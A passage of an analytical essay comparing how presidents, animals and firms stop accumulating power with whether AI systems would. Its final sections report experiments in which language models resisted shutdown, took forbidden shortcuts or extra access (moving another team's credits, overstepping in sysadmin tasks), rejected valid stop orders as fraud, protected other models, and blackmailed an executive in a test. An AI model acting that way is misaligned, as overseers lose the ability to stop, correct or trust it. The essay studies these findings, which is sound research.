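| Write a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Get the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. Term limits seem to have affected how they tried to stay more than whether they tried.

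Presidents also seem to have asked for as much as they could get. Sixteen of the 40 proposed amendments were to abolish term limits altogether, and all 16 passed. Only nine of the other 24, which were less extreme, passed. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that the most powerful presidents abolish the limit so that they never have to face it again, while weaker ones ask for an extra term. This seems more likely than legislators and voters preferring the more extreme proposal.

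These counts leave out leaders who wanted to stay but didn't try. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay, but said he hadn't tried because he knew it would never work. Versteeg and colleagues count him as making no attempt. They count Frederick Chiluba of Zambia as having tried, because he backed an amendment, though he withdrew his support the day before it was due in parliament, when he realised that he might lose. The two men may have differed only in when they realised that they couldn't stay. The two-thirds success rate is a poor guide to the chances of presidents who didn't try, since many of them probably expected to fail.

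### Cases from 2025 and 2026

President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador won a second consecutive term in 2024, after judges appointed by his allies reinterpreted a ban on consecutive terms. At that time, one legislature had to approve a constitutional change and the next had to ratify it. An amendment in January 2025 removed this delay, according to Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador's Democracy Is Dying* (2025). On 31 July, Bukele's allies approved the abolition of presidential term limits and ratified it two hours later. The vote was 57 to 3, according to the Washington Examiner's *El Salvador approves indefinite presidential reelection and extends terms to six years* (2025). The changes also lengthened terms from five years to six, ended run-off elections and shortened Bukele's current term so that the next election would be in 2027, according to International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves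 indefinite presidential re-election* (2025).

*Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026) lists five other countries where presidents took steps in 2025 to stay in office longer: Cameroon, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti and Guinea-Bissau. Chad's military government abolished term limits and lengthened terms from five years to seven. Djibouti's lawmakers removed an age limit so that Ismail Omar Guelleh, in office since 1999, could run for a sixth term. In Guinea-Bissau, Umaro Sissoco Embaló had postponed an election by a year, but the army overthrew him when the vote took place in November.

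If Donald Trump means what he says, US law, rather than a lack of interest, is keeping him from seeking a third term. He wore a "Trump 2028" hat at a dinner in July 2026, but in August he called the law against a third term "very strong", according to Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked, while calling law 'very strong'* (2026). He later said on a podcast that he would like to run again but that the 22nd Amendment prevents it, according to the Free Press Journal's *'I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance'*. Changing that amendment requires the approval of three-quarters of the states.

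### What leaders lose by leaving

Leaders who lose office may end up in exile, in jail or dead. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that this happened to about 8% of those who lost office in a regular way, such as an election, and 80% of those who lost it irregularly, for instance in a coup. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) reports that among Sub-Saharan African rulers who had lost power since the end of the Cold War, 23% went into exile, around 8% went to jail and 5% were killed.

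Suppose a president values another term at 110, a safe retirement at 100 and prison at −100. An attempt to stay succeeds two times in three and sets back his other aims by 5 either way. If it fails, he is equally likely to retire safely or go to prison, so failure is worth 0 on average. Trying is then worth about 68.

- If he can retire safely, leaving is worth 100, so he leaves.
- If he has a 40% chance of prison even when he leaves on time, leaving is worth only 20, so he tries to stay.

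This president barely prefers office to retirement, but he tries to stay whenever leaving carries more than about a 16% chance of prison. A president who loved power enough to value another term at 1,000 would try in both cases. Someone who saw only the attempt couldn't tell whether the president feared prison or loved power.

Some evidence suggests that these stakes matter. In *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy*, Baturo (2010) argues that whether presidents try to overstay depends on how much their office is worth and how likely they are to keep their assets and immunity from prosecution after leaving. He expects office to be worth most in countries with large public sectors and widespread corruption. His later book, *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Term Limits*, adds concern about losing status. Corruption makes office more profitable and leaving it riskier, since it gives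 prosecutors something to investigate.

Chiluba would have had good reason to worry. After he stepped down, the Zambian authorities prosecuted him for corruption, though a court eventually acquitted him. Choosing a friendly successor doesn't guarantee safety. José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola handed power in 2017 to a man from his own party, who soon dismissed dos Santos's daughter as head of the state oil company. Prosecutors later put dos Santos's son on trial.

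Staying past the limit is also dangerous. Among leaders in Ginsburg and colleagues' data who had left office, 20 of 53 overstayers lost power irregularly, compared with 21 of 259 who served exactly as long as the constitution allowed. If Goemans's percentages apply to both groups, about 34% of the overstayers and 14% of the others would have ended up in exile, in jail or dead. Overstaying therefore looks like a poor way for an average leader to stay safe, but a leader who has stolen money or ordered killings may face greater danger whether he stays or leaves.

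Fear of what happens after leaving office can also influence other decisions. Goemans reports that German and Russian leaders in the First World War kept fighting after they realised they were losing, partly to avoid being removed from office and then punished.

If fear keeps leaders in office, a safe way out should persuade some of them to leave. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, calls exile a "golden parachute" that long let unpopular rulers step down without punishment. Ferdinand Marcos went from the Philippines to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier from Haiti to the French Riviera, and Idi Amin from Uganda to a villa in Saudi Arabia. All three had already lost control of their countries, so their exile suggests that safety matters to a ruler about to fall, but not that these men would have accepted the same offer at the height of their power.

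Oil and other natural resources could also make leaders more reluctant to leave, because they provide money for soldiers and supporters without much need for taxes. Grothe and Vaughan's list of long-serving leaders includes those of oil exporters such as Equatorial Guinea, the Republic of the Congo, Azerbaijan and Russia, as well as those of countries that don't export oil, such as Rwanda, Togo and Djibouti. The list can't show how much resource wealth matters, because it leaves out the leaders of oil-rich countries who left office.

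### Courts, parties and protesters

In the recent data, Versteeg and colleagues found only one national court that stopped a president, Colombia's Constitutional Court. It prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, although he had already amended the constitution to get a second. Niger's court tried to stop its president and failed. Courts helped the president in 30% of the successful attempts, often because the president controlled them.

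Public resistance was much more effective, and defeated most of the amendments that failed. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the national legislature. Courts and the public can also work together. In Senegal, Macky Sall tried to delay the February 2024 election, but civil society strongly opposed the move and the Constitutional Council blocked it. The vote took place in March.

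A president who wants to stay in power may still leave on time because his own allies want his job. In Indonesia, powerful members of the ruling coalition prevented Joko Widodo from seeking a third term. Mexico, which one party ruled for about seventy years, is an even clearer example. Versteeg and colleagues count eleven presidents from that party between 1938 and 2000, and each left after a single six-year term, although the elections were far from fair. Ginsburg and colleagues speculate that term limits help autocracies hold together by assuring potential rivals that they will get a turn.

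Many presidents stop where resistance begins and go further when it weakens, which fits the limited-capability reply. But it doesn't show that all of them would stay indefinitely if nobody resisted. Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, for example, changed the constitution to allow a second term and left when it ended. Leaders who overstayed by amending the constitution typically remained for about four more years, compared with six for those who replaced it and ten for those who suspended it. Those who amended it may have wanted less time, or may have been unable to get more.

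We also can't rely on what leaders say when they first take power. In 1986, Yoweri Museveni of Uganda blamed Africa's problems on leaders who "want to overstay in power". Parliament later removed the two-term limit and then the age limit for him, and in January 2026 he won a seventh term. He may have been insincere in 1986, come to like power more, or made enemies he now fears.

### Leaders who left on time or early

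In 174 of the 234 recent cases, nobody made a serious attempt to get around the limit. Rawlings's case shows that some of these presidents would have liked to stay. Others were worried about the consequences. Leonid Kuchma of Ukraine said he had ruled out a third term because he didn't want to turn his country into a "pariah state". This could reflect concern for Ukraine, or for how other governments would treat him.

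George Washington is better evidence of restraint, because no law required him to leave. His decision not to seek a third term in 1796 set a precedent that lasted nearly 150 years (Osborne, 2026, *Can a US president run for a third term?*). Voters helped enforce the precedent, so it didn't depend on personal modesty alone. They rejected Theodore Roosevelt when he sought a third term in 1912. Franklin Roosevelt won a third and a fourth term, and the country then made the custom law.

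Some more recent leaders gave up power they could probably have kept. Nelson Mandela left the South African presidency in 1999, aged 80, after one term, although the constitution allowed two. Jacinda Ardern, who faced no term limit, resigned as prime minister of New Zealand in 2023 and said she no longer had enough energy for the job. Neither seems to have left simply out of fear of prosecution. But because Mandela was old and Ardern's popularity was falling, they gave up less than a young and popular leader would have.

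It is hard to say how common such departures are. Of the 292 leaders in the older data who left before reaching their limit, 94 lost power irregularly and 26 died. Only 11 are recorded as retiring, which in this data means leaving because of poor health. Another 150 left by regular means, mostly through elections, but this group could include both leaders who lost and leaders who chose not to run.

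A good life after office makes leaving easier. Baturo's *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders* studied what 1,171 leaders did after they left office between 1960 and 2010. Almost half of those who avoided exile and jail stayed in politics. Baturo and Mikhaylov's *Blair disease?* (2016) found that one in seven leaders of democracies went into business. Bill and Hillary Clinton earned $140 million from speeches between 2007 and 2015, according to Democratic Audit. Barack Obama told African leaders in 2015 that he was "looking forward to life after being president".

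Democracy probably explains part of this pattern, since it protects former leaders from revenge and makes it harder to overstay. Baturo thinks that seeing earlier presidents live well also makes it easier for a leader to go. Although a comfortable retirement shows that leaving was attractive, it doesn't show that the leader would have turned down another term if one had been easily available.

Some leaders may also leave because they expect to return. Dixon and Landau argue that presidents comply more readily with term limits that let them run again later. A president who sits out one term may therefore still intend to regain power.

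### Whether representatives want to be senators

Politicians face a similar choice long before they become president. In 1979, the political scientist David Rohde studied which members of the US House of Representatives ran for higher office. He assumed that almost all of them would take a Senate seat if they could have it without cost or risk. Those who stayed in the House might therefore be just as ambitious as those who ran, but have worse chances or be less willing to take risks.

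Suppose a representative values her House seat at 100, a Senate seat at 160 and having neither at 0. She usually has to give up her House seat to run for the Senate, so she should run only if her chance of winning is above 62.5%. She might run when a senator retires but not against a popular incumbent. She might go her whole career without a good enough opportunity, and an observer could easily conclude that she was content in the House.

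Rohde's assumption fits the broad pattern of American political careers. Nearly half of all senators have served in the House, while senators almost never leave to run for the House. Rohde also found that representatives were more likely to run for higher office when the opportunity was better and when they had taken electoral risks before.

But the assumption is hard to test directly, because hardly any representatives are simply offered a Senate seat. Those who never run may include some who would refuse one, perhaps because they like their committee work or don't want to represent a whole state. Wanting a Senate seat is also very different from wanting unlimited power. A representative who would happily accept the seat if offered it might have no wish to be president, let alone to abolish elections.

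### How far leaders resemble other people

Ambitious people are probably more likely to reach high office, so leaders are poor evidence about what people in general want. They are much better evidence about what capable people do when they have a real chance to keep power, because most people never get that chance. Leaders may also matter more in practice, since a country's future depends more on what its president does than on what a typical citizen would do in office.

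Elections don't reliably filter out leaders who will try to stay past their limits. In the recent data, leaders who first gained power through democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts. Democracies still have a much better record overall, but Ginsburg and colleagues say they don't know whether this is because democracies choose different leaders or because they enforce the limits.

Grothe and Vaughan found that in at least 36 countries the current head of state had changed the rules to stay in power or benefited from such a change. Looking only at current leaders makes clinging to power seem more common than it is, because leaders who stay longer are more likely to be in office at any given time. If three out of four leaders left after eight years and the fourth stayed for 32, only a quarter of leaders would overstay, but they would be running about 57% of countries at any given time.

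Treisman finds that autocrats who favour reform tend either to introduce democracy or to lose power fairly quickly, so the ones who last are rarely reformers. An autocrat who has ruled for 30 years is therefore a poor guide to what most autocrats wanted when they took power. But the wants of long-lasting leaders affect far more years of government than the wants of those who left sooner.

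## Which limits would carry over to trained AI systems

Whether an AI system would stop gathering resources where animals, people and firms do depends on what causes each limit and whether the system's training or surroundings would cause it too. Birds are limited because fat ones have trouble escaping hawks, managers because they get tired, and presidents because they grow old, depend on allies and fear prison.

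Most of the evidence comes from language models. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a large amount of text, then reward it for giving useful answers and completing tasks. It becomes an AI agent when it can also use tools, for instance to run commands on a computer.

| Limit | What causes it in animals, people and firms | Whether an AI system would share it |
|---|---|---|
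| Opportunity cost | Time and effort have other uses | Yes, but less so if it can run many copies of itself |
| Limited capability | Weakness, ignorance and strong rivals | For now, but developers are working to remove it |
| Satiation | Natural selection, where too much of something did harm | Only if training or design supplies it |
| Competing values | Evolution, upbringing and culture | Partly, depending on how well training carries over to new situations |
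| Outside checks | Laws, competitors and employees who can refuse | Only while people maintain them |
| Short lives | Ageing and death | It doesn't age, but many runs end with the task |

### Drives and limits that come from evolution

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* that people misjudge AI because every intelligent creature they know evolved. Animals stop leaving descendants when they die, so the need to survive shaped all their abilities. Training instead adjusts the numbers inside a model to make it better at its tasks, and staying in existence isn't one of those tasks. Drexler compares training to breeding domestic animals, which made them more useful to people and less fit for the wild. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the same comparison in an essay for Human Progress, drawing on a paper he wrote with Simon Friederich. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and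 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador likewise argued in 2019 that the drive to dominate comes from evolution rather than from intelligence.

This removes one reason to expect AI systems to preserve themselves, but the argument for instrumental convergence never depended on that reason. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off although it has no ancestors and no fear of death. Drexler accepts the convergence argument for systems that pursue final goals, but he doubts that training produces such systems by default, since today's models mostly perform tasks when asked.

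Boudry points out that no chess program resists being switched off just as it is about to win. But an ordinary chess program searches only over chess moves, so protecting its power supply is never an option it could choose or reject.

An AI system without an evolved wish to dominate would also lack evolved limits such as fullness and fatigue. Great tits limit how much fat they store because hawks caught more of the fatter birds, and people's guts release hormones that help to end a meal. If a developer gave an AI system a goal with no upper limit, it would have no inherited mechanism of this kind to make it stop. Its different origins therefore give little reason to expect either greed or restraint, and whether it accumulates resources without limit depends on what training instills instead.

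Language models may also pick up human drives from human writing, which often describes people who fear death and want promotions. Drexler calls this mimicry, and thinks developers can change such learned patterns more easily than they could change a basic drive. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve one another. The researchers suggested the models might be copying the human instinct to protect others. Models could learn restraint in the same way, since human writing also describes people who retire early. But models don't eat, so they would have to apply what they have read about feeling full to money or computing power by analogy.

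### Trained foragers

Opportunity cost is the easiest limit to produce by training. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained twelve agents by trial and error in a simulated world with two patches of reward. A patch yielded about 1% less with each step an agent spent in it, and refilled when the agent entered the other one. The agents learned to leave after about 122 steps on average, when the patch yielded roughly 30% of its original reward. They stayed about ten steps longer for every extra metre between the patches.

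The agents that Wispinski and colleagues studied stayed in a patch 15.8 steps longer than is optimal under the marginal value theorem, much as rats and people stay too long. But the training method made the agents give less weight to later rewards. Once the researchers allowed for this, the agents stayed only 0.9 steps too long, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

An agent can therefore learn when to leave a patch without any history of hunger or predators. But these agents gave no sign of having enough. They kept moving between the patches until the episode ended after 3,600 steps.

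Opportunity cost may also restrain software less than it restrains animals. A bird can't pick berries at two bushes at once, but a program with spare computers can run a second copy of itself, so taking on another project uses computing power without taking time from the first.

### Keeping a quantity at a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models stop when they should. Two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, played simple number games, ten times each for 100 steps. In one game, the model had to keep a quantity near a target as it randomly rose and fell. Both models mostly succeeded, and did nothing when the quantity was too high.

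Both models did much worse with two quantities, even though the quantities were independent. They often started well and then pushed one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini played sensibly for about 40 steps and finished 227 units above a target of 100. In another, it finished almost 11,000 units above. Near the end of that run, it earned 325 points for adding 325 units and lost more than 100,000 points for exceeding the target.

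In another game, the models divided ten units per step between two stocks with diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku eventually put everything into the first stock. By the end of one run, putting ten more units there earned about 0.9 points, while putting them in the second would have earned about 6.3.

An agent that was greedy for points would have switched, so greed is a poor explanation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been repeating the pattern of their earlier answers or falling back on a habit of maximising. They don't report overall failure rates, and newer models may do better. Still, these models did not reliably stop, even though they had clear instructions and saw their losses at every step.

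### Building in a stopping point

Developers could instead try to build a system with its own stopping point. Keramati and Gutkin's model provides one through a homeostatic reward, which turns negative once the animal passes its set point. A simpler method is to give the system a finite goal, but in Bostrom's example, a machine with only 32 paperclips to make would go on counting them forever.

Even a tiny penalty for each count would solve this particular problem. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 100, that the machine assigns a 99% probability to having reached it, and that each count halves the remaining uncertainty. The first count is then worth 0.5, the second 0.25, the sixth about 0.016 and the seventh about 0.008. The machine would stop after six counts if the penalty were 0.01, but would never stop if there were no penalty.

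A penalty for using resources has to cover every resource the machine could use. If it covers only the owner's electricity, the machine has a reason to do its counting on other people's computers. A developer could also tell the machine to accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. The machine would then have no need to keep counting, but buying a box of paperclips and seizing a paperclip factory might both meet that threshold, and nothing in the goal favours buying the box.

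Another proposal is to make AI systems averse to risk where resources are concerned, so that they prefer a modest, safe income to a gamble on a fortune. Suppose that x units of resources are worth

1 − e^(−x/10)

to a system. A safe income of 30 units is worth 0.95, a million units are worth almost exactly 1, and nothing is worth 0. If a failed attempt to seize the million leaves the system with nothing, it should try only if its chance of success is above 95%. Raising its income to 50 units increases the required chance to 99.3%. A system that valued every unit equally would give up the 30 units for a chance of just 0.003%.

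This would make good behaviour cheap to buy, but the system would still seize the million if it were certain to succeed. If its owners planned to take away its income, it would have nothing to lose, and would have reason to try even if it were very unlikely to succeed. Developers would also have to instil this attitude to risk, and they can't test whether they have succeeded by giving the system a real chance to take over the world.

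A further approach is to make a system indifferent to how long it runs. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button made the game last longer. They measured the agents' neutrality about the length of the game by

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the chance that the game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, an agent scores 1 if it makes them equally likely and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Cullen and colleagues' agents came close to the maximum while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

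Thorstad objects that neutrality could make agents much less useful. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game ten. An ordinary agent would always prolong the game and get ten coins, while a neutral one would average 5.5. The loss grows with the value of the extra time, so it is largest when the most good work is left to do.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and carried on between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that allowing the shutdown took priority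 over any other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

| Instructions to the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
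| As above, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The measure was strict because it counted a model as not complying if it tried to submit its answers before shutting down. The model was also often confused. It raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of its failures to comply when there was no warning, and in 89% when there was one.

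The last row of the table is the most informative, because a system that valued survival for its own sake should resist shutdown just as hard after finishing its work, and Gemini never did. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) also concludes that resistance to shutdown comes from pursuing a goal with the right tools and awareness of the situation rather than from a survival instinct.

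This counts against an inherited will to live, but it fits instrumental convergence well, since the chess robot also resists shutdown only for the sake of its task. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that the models treated avoiding shutdown as useful but gave more weight to clear instructions. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about a single task needn't reflect any general tendency towards self-preservation. Both descriptions fit the results, but they predict different behaviour in situations the instructions don't cover.

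Thorstad adds that none of these tests involved serious harm. A request to stop is also a warning that carrying on might be dangerous, so a system that cares about the consequences has a reason to obey that was absent in the maths problems. We therefore still don't know how a model would respond to an urgent request to stop causing a catastrophe.

### Taking more than the task needs

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measured how often AI agents overstep in ordinary computer work. Seven models maintained a Linux system for a total of 2,800 tasks. An automated judge flagged 51 cases in which a model took more access, resources or control than it needed, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. Corrected rates ranged from 0% to 5.6% per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it tended to start the next tasks in the queue before anyone had assigned them.

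In half of the runs, the models also received a warning that the operators would terminate them if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests. The warning didn't increase power-seeking, which the judge flagged in 1% of tasks with the warning alone and 2% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the warning in a fairly harmless way, by openly going back to fix tasks it had failed when its pass rate slipped to 69%.

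The models were less willing to stop work. When they received an alert with the correct security code and an instruction to abandon a task, GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts as attempted fraud. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately from power-seeking. Refusing may have been sensible caution, since attackers do send fake instructions, but the operator still couldn't stop the work. *SurvAIval* (2026), a newer benchmark, therefore has separate records of whether the shutdown happens and how the agent objects.

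In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut. For example, a model might have to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget while another team had credits to spare. Across 1,680 trials under varied circumstances, models took the shortcut 86 times (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those.

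Models took a forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 trials when the approved method worked and in 37 of 210 when it didn't. Telling the model that the task was critical or that its existence was at stake made no difference. In trials where the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it was useless for the task, which is good evidence that they used shortcuts partly as a means to an end.

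In one trial, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and moved exactly that amount from another team's account. It broke the rules to get resources, but it didn't build up a reserve. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

A better alternative also reduced rule-breaking. In a follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 trials when the approved method didn't work, but in only 4 of 18 when they also had an approved way to report the problem. A simple reminder of the policy had the same effect, so reducing rule-breaking didn't always require a new option.

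### Role-play and real consequences

Tests with more dramatic scenarios find much more misbehaviour. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) put models in charge of a company's financial records and told them they would lose the job if the company kept making losses. Most of the models resorted to risky behaviour. In another well-known test, a Claude model learned from company emails that it would be replaced, found evidence of an executive's affair, and blackmailed him.

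Boudry thinks the model resorted to blackmail because it was continuing a story. The emails supplied a villain, a secret and a deadline, and worried colleagues wrote about the shutdown as if a friend were about to die. This plausibly explains why dramatic tests and ordinary ones give different results. It also implies that the blackmail is weak evidence of how often a model would behave this way at work.

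Boudry acknowledges that role-play can still do damage if the model has access to real email and bank accounts. Suppose that people running a security test tell a model it is in a simulation, but mistakenly connect it to the internet. If the model dismisses signs that its surroundings are real, it could break into another organisation's systems while treating the attack as part of the simulation.

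Such a model would cause harm while doing its assigned work, even if lasting power wasn't one of its goals, because its concern for others was too weak or too easily set aside to prevent the harm.

### Whether trained values hold up

Competing values could restrain a system even when it was sure to succeed, so it matters whether training can instil them. They would also have to hold in situations the developers never anticipated.

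Some theorists expect trained values to give little protection in new situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, building on theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any set of values that would have done well in training. Suppose the system cares enough about the future and faces a new choice between shutting down and entering one of nine states that it could return to repeatedly. For each set of values that favours shutdown, swapping the value placed on shutdown with the value placed on any one of the nine states gives an equally likely set that doesn't. Shutdown would therefore be the best choice for at most about one set of values in ten.

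Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one. Language models also learn general concepts such as theft and can apply them to new cases. He is surely right that training on one case affects behaviour in similar ones. But he accepts that models don't handle unfamiliar situations perfectly, and even a rare failure could matter a great deal in a very powerful system.

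Convergence arguments of this kind depend on how an agent chooses its plans. Suppose 100 plans would finish a job and 95 of them involve theft. An agent that picks one at random will probably steal. An honest agent will keep looking until it finds one of the other five, or give up. Honesty is harder when there are fewer honest plans, but the agent's psychology determines whether it stays honest anyway.

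Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objected in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the usual argument for power-seeking treats a model as if it single-mindedly pursued one narrow goal. He wrote that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex.

Psychological complexity doesn't guarantee restraint, though. A quarter of presidents who reached their term limits tried to stay in office. Critics also argue that systems which pursue goals more single-mindedly may get more done, so competition could favour them even if today's models are less single-minded. However, a model can understand that extra computers would help it write a program and still write the program without trying to get them, because that is what its training rewarded. Models' low rates of overstepping in ordinary work are consistent with this,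 though most of the tasks gave them little to gain from more power.

### Ability, oversight and time

Lack of capability is the limit that AI developers are trying hardest to remove. More capable models don't always overstep more. The most capable models in Schlatter's experiment resisted shutdown the most, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in the office tasks. Persistence may matter as much as skill. In Azarm and colleagues' tests, tasks that took 16 to 20 rounds of commands led to power-seeking about nine times as often as those that took five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast, which usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five rounds, had a corrected power-seeking rate of zero. Some of its good behaviour may therefore disappear if its developers train it to keep trying.

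Outside checks have to come from people. A firm depends on employees who can refuse an order or report it. If it replaced them with copies of one model, it could lose this protection, because the copies might all follow the same bad order. If AI systems monitor one another, the check could also be weaker because some models tend to protect other models. Warnings may not help much either. In half of the runs, Azarm and colleagues told the models that reviewers would look for shortcuts. The judge flagged power-seeking in 2.1% of tasks with this warning alone and 2.0% with no warning. But power-seeking was so rare that the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

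An AI system doesn't age, but it may still have a short time horizon. Boudry recommends that developers make every goal conditional and temporary, so that a system pursues it only while running and always subject to new instructions. Drexler argues that AI systems can keep knowledge from one job to the next without any lasting self to preserve. Both proposals are feasible, but companies will also want agents that can manage a project for months or years, and a longer job gives an agent more reason to gather resources. Suppose acquiring extra computers takes an agent 100 hours and saves it 10 hours a week. That isn't worthwhile for a job that lasts a month, but over a year the agent would save 520 hours of work for the 100 it spent.
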